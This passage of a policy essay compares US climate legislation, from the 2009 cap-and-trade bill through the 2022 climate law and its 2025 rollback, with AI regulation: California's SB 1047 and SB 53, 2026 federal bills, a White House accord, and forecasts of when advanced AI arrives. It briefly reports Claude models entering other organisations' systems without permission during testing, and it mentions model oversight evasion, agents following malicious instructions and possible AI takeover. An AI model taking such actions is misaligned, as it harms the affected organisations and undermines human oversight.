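Most of the credits had no spending limit, so the cost depended on how many people claimed them. Second Thoughts gives a range from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion or more, and Goldman Sachs estimated $1.2 trillion. A high cost would be partly good news, because it would mean more clean power. An open-ended credit fixes only the reward, so both the emissions avoided and the public cost are uncertain.

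In 2023 *Science* published a comparison of nine models of the law's effects. On average, the models projected that US emissions in 2030 would be 37% below the 2005 level with the law (range 33–40%) and 28% below without it. The table compares this with the 2009 bill.

| | Waxman-Markey | Inflation Reduction Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Falling cap with tradable allowances | Tax credits, grants and loans |
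| Emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | 42% lower for covered sources, before offsets | 33–40% lower for the whole economy |
| Status of that figure | Legal limit | Forecast |
| Who would notice the cost | Energy users, with much of the money returned to them | Mostly large companies and drug makers |
| Final votes | House 219–212, no Senate vote | House 220–207, Senate 51–50 |

The 2022 law accounted for only about nine of the 37 percentage points, although the emissions figures look similar. It also set no annual limit on emissions, whereas the cap would have tightened until 2050.

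### What the 2009–2010 defeat contributed

The defeat most clearly influenced the choice of policy instrument. Democrats had seen colleagues lose their seats after voting for a bill that opponents called an energy tax, and Manchin's advertisement was a reminder that such attacks worked. By 2020 neither Biden nor the Sunrise Movement was asking for a national carbon market. The defeat may also have discouraged Democrats from trying again for Republican votes, although a decade of party conflict on other subjects would probably have done so anyway.

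Markey worked on both the 2009 bill and the 2022 law, and Gina McCarthy, who ran the EPA's air office from 2009, became Biden's climate adviser. Second Thoughts attributes many of the law's well-made details to organisations that had spent years developing policies and building relationships with politicians and their staff. But the Environmental Defense Fund and its peers were decades old by 2009 and would have survived without Waxman-Markey, while Sunrise grew partly out of frustration with them. The law's tax credits also have precedents older than the bill, the closest being the 1992 credit and the 2009 stimulus.

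Supporters of cap-and-trade gained little from its defeat except some lessons. Those lessons were useful, but supporters could have learned most of them with less loss. The 1993 energy tax had already given Democrats one warning about charging voters for energy.

Second Thoughts also credits decades of work with making the public ready for large-scale action. That account makes success sound too assured, given how close the vote was. If about 30,000 votes in Georgia had been different, or Manchin had refused once more, the bill would have failed despite the organisations' work. Their preparation mattered because they had a detailed set of tax credits ready when the chance came.

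The 2022 law could reasonably be called a delayed success. It had the same aim as the earlier bill and the support of many of the same groups, and projected US emissions for 2030 came close to the earlier proposed cap. Waiting had also made each ton of emissions cheaper to avoid. The case against this view is that Congress supported clean energy without limiting emissions, and so gave up the guarantee that a limit provides. The law passed because it imposed few visible costs, and it did nothing about emissions from the twelve years in between.

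Climate legislation returned in another form with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which had a real but smaller effect and which Congress cut back substantially in 2025. Because no cap passed, the 2010 defeat does not count as a delay under the definitions used here.

### California's second attempt

The shortest completed cycle of defeat and return in AI legislation took one year. California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

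SB 1047 had passed California's Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and its Senate by 29 to 9, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side. In a poll with neutral wording agreed by supporters and opponents, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and Anthropic came to favour it after the legislature accepted some of its suggestions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several wealthy investors, including Ron Conway, a donor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021.

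In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. Astral Codex Ten thought nobody really held this view. Newsom later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. That supports the suspicion, because the same objection should have led him to veto SB 53.

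| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | None |
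| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Data centers | Check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a large model | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

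SB 53 kept the parts of SB 1047 that reveal what a company is doing and dropped the parts that could stop the company from acting. It also lowered the penalties. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first serious violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters warned that the industry had rejected the mildest deal it would ever get, and that unions and critics of big technology companies would write the next bill. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, urged them not to take that route. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Scott Wiener's second bill roughly followed this suggestion but left out audits.

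Newsom had also appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten treated the appointment as a way of covering his tracks. The group's June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match it, and Newsom could hardly reject advice he had asked for. Advocates who lose a vote often dismiss such commissions, but this one's recommendations supplied most of the law's content.

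SB 53 resembles the Inflation Reduction Act in that its author removed what the decisive opponents could not accept. But the tax credits that remained in the 2022 act were meant to reduce emissions directly, while a published safety plan reduces risk only if someone reads it and can make the company do better. SB 53 has had more influence as a model for other legislatures, since a mild law is easier to copy.

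### The federal bills of 2026

The thresholds in SB 53 reappeared in Congress nine months later. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and defined a catastrophic risk, much as California does, as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Roll Call, companies would have had to explain how they protected unreleased models from theft and managed the risks of using them internally, including the risk that a model would evade oversight. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so the total for a continuing violation could have been much higher than California's maximum.

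OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, published its own plan the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The company had reason to like a federal version of rules it already had to follow, particularly if the federal law stopped states from adding more. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the Obernolte-Trahan draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

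Obernolte introduced the revised bill, the Frontier Act, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill restored outside checks and a power to stop a dangerous model, both of which California had dropped, so AI legislation has not simply become weaker with each attempt.

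But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 came from a president who opposed new rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

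1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
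4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The language about hacking was a response to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as an achievement in itself.

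It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

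OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Two years later all three agreed to hire auditors. They may have changed their minds after the hacking incidents, or they may find audits acceptable as long as nobody can punish them for the results. The first audits should help show which explanation is right, because a company that accepts audits only for show is unlikely to publish an unfavourable finding.

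### The Congress of 2027

Democrats have many proposals for the Congress that meets in January. In a letter to his party's two candidates for majority leader on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a first-day plan to support outside evaluation of models, address cyberattacks and biological risks, and hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to create a special committee on AI and consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human control.

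House Democrats were preparing bills on data centers' effect on energy prices and on companies' liability for harm caused by their products, according to a Reuters report summarised in Wilkins (2026), *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. Liability would bring back something close to the core of SB 1047. Making a company pay after harm occurs gives it a reason to be careful without telling it which tests to run. Liability is less useful against a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

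The president could veto any of these bills. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this favours a light law addressing a few core concerns. The institute would prefer a light law in any case, but the point about the veto is sound. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

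2007 is therefore a closer climate precedent for 2027 than 2022 is. Democrats had just won Congress in a midterm election, and George W. Bush, who opposed a carbon cap, was president. That December they sent him a bill raising fuel economy standards for cars to 35 miles per gallon by 2020, and he signed it. To get it through the Senate, they dropped a renewable electricity requirement and then, after falling one vote short of the 60 they needed, a tax increase on oil companies. Cars became more efficient as a result. A comparable AI law might require outside audits and incident reports, and leave liability and any power to halt a model for later.

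### What a subsidy for AI safety would look like

Climate advocates got further when they stopped trying to charge for pollution and pushed for subsidies for clean energy instead. Congress could likewise pay for AI safety by funding research on making models reliable, giving companies a tax credit for outside testing, or expanding the government's own testing institute. Such spending would pass the Byrd rule much more easily than a mandate, and few voters would object to it. The public computing cluster planned in California's SB 53 is a small step of this kind, since it would let researchers outside the big companies work on large models.

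But the comparison has a serious weakness, because a safety test does not replace a dangerous model the way solar power replaces coal power. Solar and coal both produce electricity, and customers cannot tell them apart, so paying for more solar reduces the use of coal. A company can accept money for safety testing and still release the dangerous model. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be the more profitable kind, and suggests that controls on nuclear weapons may be a better guide than climate policy.

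That may be too pessimistic about some kinds of safety. Businesses do not want to buy a model that breaks into other people's computers, so research that prevents this could pay for itself. Cheaper safety methods can also make rules easier to pass. Second Thoughts gives the example of watermarks that identify AI-generated content, which a government can require only once a reliable method exists. But customers care much less about risks that fall on everyone else, such as a model helping a stranger make a biological weapon.

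Money is also a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for energy. Replacing power plants and cars costs trillions of dollars, whereas Second Thoughts predicts that safety measures will cost very little by comparison. A leading developer mainly fears delay. If it holds back a model for three months of extra testing, it loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, and no tax credit of a plausible size would make up for that.

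So the useful equivalent of a subsidy for AI companies is probably something they want more than cash. The federal bills of 2026 offer relief from differing state laws. Congress could also offer faster grid connections, access to federal land or government contracts to companies that meet safety conditions. The Inflation Reduction Act took this approach to wages. It paid energy developers five times as much if they met its wage standards, which gave most large projects a strong reason to comply even though the law didn't require them to. Similarly, an AI developer could get full access to federal power and land only if an outside evaluator had tested its models.

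This would work only on companies that needed the benefit. A developer with enough private electricity and no government business could refuse the conditions, and its models might be the ones that most needed testing.

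## How much of the later policy was undone

A Republican Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act less than three years after Biden signed it, even though the law sent much of its money to places that vote Republican. Supporters had also thought subsidies would be harder for Congress to take away than a carbon cap, because people would already be receiving the money.

### Why supporters expected the law to last

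Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law creates groups that defend or attack it. The defence is strongest when many people benefit, know which law helped them, and would notice losing it. The 2010 health reform is the usual recent example. By 2017 it had helped about 20 million Americans get insurance, and when Senate Republicans tried to repeal parts of it that July, they lost 49 to 51. John McCain, who had once sponsored bills to cap carbon emissions, cast the deciding vote.

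The climate law's most visible benefits were factories and power plants. In 2024 CNN analysed data from MIT and the research firm Rhodium Group and found that nearly 78% of the clean energy investment announced since the law passed was in Republican congressional districts. These districts have most of the open land for wind and solar farms, and many are in southern states where building a factory is cheap.

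Some of their representatives defended the credits. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson in a letter not to repeal credits that companies had already relied on. In March 2025, 21 signed a similar letter, and four Republican senators followed in April.

At least 20 of those 21 House members then voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed in its final form by 218 votes to 214 on 3 July 2025. If two of them had voted no instead, the bill would have failed on a tie. Of the four senators, only Thom Tillis voted no, and his main objection was to the cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

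One reason for their votes is that the bill also extended the 2017 tax cuts, which were about to expire. A Republican who blocked it to save a solar credit would have raised taxes on nearly everyone in the district. Cutting the energy credits also saved roughly $500 billion over ten years, which helped pay for the tax cuts. The 2017 health repeal was a separate bill, so senators could reject it without giving up anything else they wanted.

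Voters also knew little about the climate law. In a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll a year after it passed, 71% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. A worker at a new battery factory had more reason to attribute the job to the company than to a tax credit, whereas people who had bought insurance under the health law knew the law was responsible. The laws' ages probably mattered less, since the health law's main benefits had been available for only three and a half years when the Senate voted on repeal.

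### What Congress cut and what it kept

The 2025 law treated the credits very differently from one another.

| Measure in the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
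| Rooftop solar and heat pumps bought by homeowners | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Factories making clean energy parts | Mostly kept, but ends for wind parts after 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Construction must begin by the end of 2027, five years earlier than before |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
| Fee on methane leaks | Postponed to 2034 |

Where the investment went explains part of this. Credits for factories fared much better than those for wind and solar farms, and factories were what Republican members had most often boasted about at home. But the credits that fared best had supporters already close to the party, such as oil companies that wanted carbon capture and utilities that wanted nuclear power. Homeowners with rooftop solar were more numerous but had no comparable lobby in Washington.

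Defenders of wind and solar won developers more time. The House version would have required them to start building within 60 days of the law's enactment. Senators including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a state that gets more than half its electricity from wind, got this extended to a year. A project that started in time generally has four years to finish, so some solar farms will still qualify if they open in 2030. In August 2025, the Treasury made the deadline harder to meet by requiring most developers to begin physical work, where previously they could count as having started by spending 5% of a project's cost.

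### Effects on emissions and clean power

Princeton University's REPEAT Project estimated that the 2025 law would raise US emissions by about 190 million tons a year in 2030 and 470 million in 2035, or roughly 3% and 7% of 2005 emissions. In the models published in *Science* in 2023, the Inflation Reduction Act lowered 2030 emissions by about nine percentage points. The baselines differ, so one estimate can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the comparison suggests that most of the Act's effect in 2030 survives. The loss grows after 2030 because projects already under way will have been finished by then. The Princeton group expected the 2025 law to reduce annual clean power generation in 2035 by over 820 terawatt-hours, which is more than all American nuclear plants produce today.

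Rhodium Group found that the law would reduce the clean generating capacity built through 2035 by 57–62%. In September 2025 the firm projected that US emissions in 2035 would be 26–35% below the 2005 level, compared with the 38–56% it had projected a year earlier. The tax changes account for only part of the difference, which also reflects the planned repeal of federal regulations and new assumptions about energy markets.

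Early sales figures are consistent with the loss of the tax credit reducing demand for electric cars. Electric cars made up about 10.5% of new car sales in the last quarter with the credit and 5.8% in the next, according to the research firm Cox Automotive. The drop overstates the effect because many buyers had hurried to beat the deadline.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The other large reversal was the EPA's attempt to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The finding rested on the Clean Air Act, so the agency acted without a vote in Congress. In its first proposal, in August 2025, the EPA argued partly that climate science was too uncertain. It relied on a report by five scientists whom the Energy Department had recruited to challenge mainstream views. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open and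 balanced advisory committees, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline.

The final rule of February 2026 dropped the argument that the science is uncertain. The EPA now says that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to matter, and that regulating them would be costly and futile. It also says it would need clearer authority from Congress to act on a question this large. In *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the Harvard program objects that the claim that vehicles emit too little to matter is itself a scientific conclusion.

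The repeal took effect on 20 April and removed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onward. Rules for other industries, which rested on similar findings, were not removed immediately. On 17 September the EPA repealed the 2024 carbon limits for many coal and gas power plants and proposed to withdraw its 2015 findings about the industry (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). The Environmental Defense Fund, which is suing the EPA over the endangerment finding, estimates that repealing the power plant limits could add 7.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide through 2047, or about 350 million tons a year, compared with a future in which the 2024 limits survive.

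Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal of the finding in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 18 February, the day the EPA formally published it. So did eighteen young people, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties followed a month later. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. On 29 July most of the challengers asked it to put the case on hold for 30 days, and by mid-August there was still no schedule. The case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

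In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects a deliberate delay and asks whether the court means to leave the case unresolved until 2029, when a Democratic president might take office. The challengers' stated reason for the delay is that the EPA replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after public comment had closed, and they want the agency to reconsider it. The procedural complaint is serious, though the delay also suits the challengers.

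It suits them because of who now sits on the Supreme Court. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes that all five justices who ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants have left the court, while three of the four dissenters remain. The administration has the opposite interest. In remarks republished by Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, said that winning before a friendly panel of the appeals court could be "the worst possible outcome" for the administration. Presumably the Supreme Court would then have less reason to take the case.

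The repeal would be permanent only if the courts accept the EPA's main argument, that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power over greenhouse gases. No later president could then use the act to regulate them unless Congress passed a new law. If the courts reject the repeal or uphold it on a narrower ground, a later administration could issue a new finding. That would take time, since Obama's EPA needed most of a year to complete the original finding and several more months to write the first vehicle standards.

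The EPA's decision that the Clean Air Act does not cover global warming could also weaken the oil industry's legal protection. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit by several states against power companies because Congress had already given the EPA the job of regulating greenhouse gas emissions. That reasoning is weaker if the EPA has no such job. In October 2026 the court heard an appeal by Suncor and ExxonMobil, which Boulder, Colorado, is suing for climate damage under state law. The EPA's decision complicates the companies' argument that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, displaces Boulder's claims.

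### What is harder to take back

A new Congress can end subsidies for solar farms, but it has little reason to close those already running. The 2025 law let existing plants keep the credits they had qualified for, which for wind usually means ten years of payments. Early in 2026, developers told the Energy Information Administration that they planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, more than 90% of it solar, wind and batteries. Part of this was a rush to meet the July deadline, so the totals for 2028 or 2029 will better show how much the industry can build without subsidies.

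Lower costs should last too, because repealing a policy does not erase what manufacturers have learned about making cheap panels and batteries. The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that electricity from new solar and onshore wind plants was generally cheaper than from new gas plants, even without subsidies. Such comparisons leave out much of the cost of keeping power available when there is little sun or wind, and tariffs on imported equipment can raise prices again.

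Grants were less secure than finished plants. The 2022 law created a fund for clean energy lending, and by early 2025 about $20 billion of it was in grantees' accounts at Citibank. The EPA announced in March 2025 that it was terminating the grants, and an appeals panel sided with the agency two to one that September. *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)* (Barry and Tigre, 2026) reports that the full court reversed that result on 4 August 2026. Five judges thought Congress's later repeal of the program probably did not affect money already paid out, but the court was evenly divided on other questions. It also kept the order to release the money on hold until at least 9 November, so the grantees still could not spend it.

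State programs have held up best where they don't need federal permission. In August 2026 an appeals court voted two to one to reject a power company's challenge to how Washington state distributes free allowances in its carbon market. California's vehicle rules are in more danger because the state needs an EPA waiver under the Clean Air Act to set its own standards. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel three such waivers, and California is contesting those votes in court. In June 2026 the federal government sued the state over its remaining limits on carbon dioxide from cars and its requirements for zero-emission vehicles.

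### What became of Biden's AI order

Executive Order 14110, the main US measure on AI in 2023, had far fewer defenders than the climate law. Biden signed it that October, and Stanford researchers counted about 150 tasks that it gave federal agencies. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI dominance. The fate of the order's main parts depended heavily on how far agencies had got in carrying them out.

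| What the order required | Progress by January 2025 | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report on training, security and safety tests of models above 10²⁶ computing operations | Commerce Department had begun collecting reports, but its permanent rule was only a proposal | Lapsed |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models | Proposed rule | Never completed |
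| Guidance on managing the risks of generative AI | Published in July 2024 | Still available for voluntary use |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders, to stop people making dangerous pathogens | Standards issued for federally funded research | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and officials missed the 90-day deadline |
| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | In force | Looser rules in April 2025 kept AI officers and checks on high-risk uses |
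| Shared computing for academic researchers | Pilot began in January 2024 | Continued |

Completed work survived better than ongoing requirements, because a published guide stays useful even if the order behind it is no longer in force, while a reporting requirement has no effect once companies can stop reporting. The rules for agencies also had some basis in older laws. Congress had already required guidance on federal use of AI in a 2020 law and inventories of that use in a 2022 law.

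The feedback test explains why revocation was so easy. The reporting duty put a small burden on a few companies and offered a diffuse benefit to everyone else, so no factory or group of patients would have noticed when it ended. The shared computing program, which had users in universities, continued. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also lasted. It reappeared in California's SB 53 and in the federal Frontier Act, probably because legislators found it easier to borrow a definition than to negotiate a new one.

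### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then jointly tested models from both companies.

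Congress never wrote the institute into law. Committees in both chambers had approved bills to do so, and that October technology companies including OpenAI joined nonprofits in asking Congress to act before the end of the year, but neither chamber passed a bill. The institute therefore depended on the next commerce secretary. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards had always been voluntary.

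CAISI's task became narrower in some ways and broader in others. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. One of its first large reports, in the autumn of 2025, found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

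The testing largely survived because the companies liked dealing with one expert office and the new administration cared about national security and China. The energy credits for nuclear power and carbon capture fared similarly. The institute's broader concern with AI's effects on society had no such backing and mostly disappeared.

### Orders, promises and laws

A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and a successor can cancel it just as easily. A future president could restore the reporting duty the same way. But developers cannot make long-term plans around such an order, and restoring it would not bring back any experienced staff the agency had lost in the meantime.

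Voluntary commitments outlived the change of president because they never depended on who held the office. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, before Biden's order, and OpenAI followed in December. Neither company withdrew its framework in January 2025. But a company can weaken its promises without a vote or a public hearing. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a central pledge not to train a more dangerous model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Promises to the White House had a similar weakness. Jennifer Wang and her co-authors scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept the commitments they made to Biden from July 2023, and the average was only slightly over half. The White House accord of 2026 is also voluntary, so it could weaken in the same way.

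California's SB 53 made one of these promises more durable by making it a legal duty. A company can still revise its framework, but it must publish the change and the reasons for it. The law does little to protect the framework's content, as xAI's bare framework shows.

Federal statutes last longer, though how long depends partly on how Congress passed them. Democrats passed the climate law through reconciliation, so Republicans needed only a simple majority to cut it. A regulatory law that needs 60 Senate votes to pass normally needs 60 to repeal, as long as the filibuster remains. The carbon cap would have had that protection if it had passed in 2010. A federal law requiring tests of frontier models would also have it, but a subsidy for AI safety passed through reconciliation would not.

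A statute has to be used by willing officials to have an effect, even if nobody repeals it. Congress did not change the section of the Clean Air Act behind the endangerment finding between 2009 and 2026, yet the EPA reached opposite conclusions about it. The Act required the agency to publish its reasons, take comments and defend itself in court, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's AI order without doing any of that. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the law would be harder for a later administration to abandon if it set a deadline for each duty and gave people a right to sue when an agency ignores a duty.

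## Time limits and other differences between climate and AI

Supporters of American climate legislation waited twelve years from July 2010, when the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade, until a climate law passed in August 2022. An equally long wait after Trump revoked Biden's AI order would delay federal rules on frontier AI until early 2037. By then AI systems may already have done the harm the rules were meant to prevent, in which case the law would be no better at preventing it than no law at all. Anyone who finds the climate case reassuring has to account for this possibility.

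### What a twelve-year delay cost the climate

Climate change has time limits too. In a 2013 response in Grist to Skocpol's report, the activist Bill McKibben called global warming the first giant "time-limited" problem people had faced, with the possible exception of the Second World War. He wrote that partial measures had helped in health care, but it was much less clear that they would help with global warming, because after such a long delay the easy first steps were no longer enough.

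Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on total emissions over time. The IPCC's central estimate is about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tons. A temperature limit therefore sets a budget for total emissions. Suppose a country emits 1 billion tons a year and has 24 billion left in its budget. If it starts cutting now, by the same amount each year, it can take 48 years to reach zero. If it waits 12 years to start, it has 12 billion tons left and must reach zero in 24 years. If it waits 24 years, it has used up the budget.

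The damage from delaying emissions cuts grows steadily, and there is no year after which cutting becomes pointless. Models of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act found that it would lower emissions in 2030 by about nine percentage points of the 2005 level, or about 630 million tons a year. Going without cuts of that size for twelve years adds about 7.5 billion tons, enough to warm the world by about 0.003°C. At $190 of damage per ton, the EPA's central estimate in 2023, the delay would cost about $1.4 trillion. The true cost was probably lower, because a law's effects take years to build up and the same subsidies would have bought less clean power in 2010.

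By this arithmetic, half the cuts prevent about half the warming, so McKibben was too gloomy about partial cuts. He was right that they may not keep the world below a particular limit. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that the climate movement confused reducing warming with staying below a limit. The goal of 1.5°C came to look like the edge of a cliff, although the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures, some with effects that would unfold over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that this did not mean they had lost.

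### How much time AI might allow

An article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within several years. It also applies to AI the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of an uninhabitable planet justifies strong climate policy. That is a good argument for starting early, but it does not establish how long AI governance can safely be delayed.

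Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The shortest prominent ones followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

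Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that second figure but disputes it. He points out that METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, which is little evidence of whether such research leads quickly to superiority in everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on slow work such as collecting data there.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. There were many sceptics as well. One was Ramez Naam, known for predicting the fall in solar prices, who had questioned the idea of rapidly self-improving AI that September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

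Larger groups of forecasters expect a longer wait. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February 2026 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The expert panel surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave the longest estimates.

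| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Patel, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI, including some robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100, and if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |

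There are reasons to discount the long forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. The expert panel's answers fit this pattern. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

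The short forecasts have a different weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August post from the same group as Lifland's, explains that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the effect of any law that slows development, which is what some advocates want. An early law could therefore postpone the deadline for later ones. All these dates are also for abilities, which may come years before any serious harm or may never lead to it.

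### Whether rules still matter afterwards

A late law can still help unless the harm has already run its course. *Notes from the other existential risk* doubts that anyone will be able to identify the day AI goes from safe to dangerous, and recommends preparations that would help in any scenario. It says climate campaigners long regarded adaptation, such as protecting towns against floods and heat, as a kind of surrender. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 and had changed his mind by 2008, but by then it had been underfunded for decades. The essay also quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also learn to limit the damage from systems that already exist.

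This reply works for harms that accumulate as emissions do. If AI helps criminals commit more fraud every year, a law passed five years late still prevents fraud in the sixth year. The article in Resources proposes wage insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a permanent public fund financed by taxes on AI, like the funds Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue. Congress could pass both after advanced AI arrives, when there would probably be more to tax.

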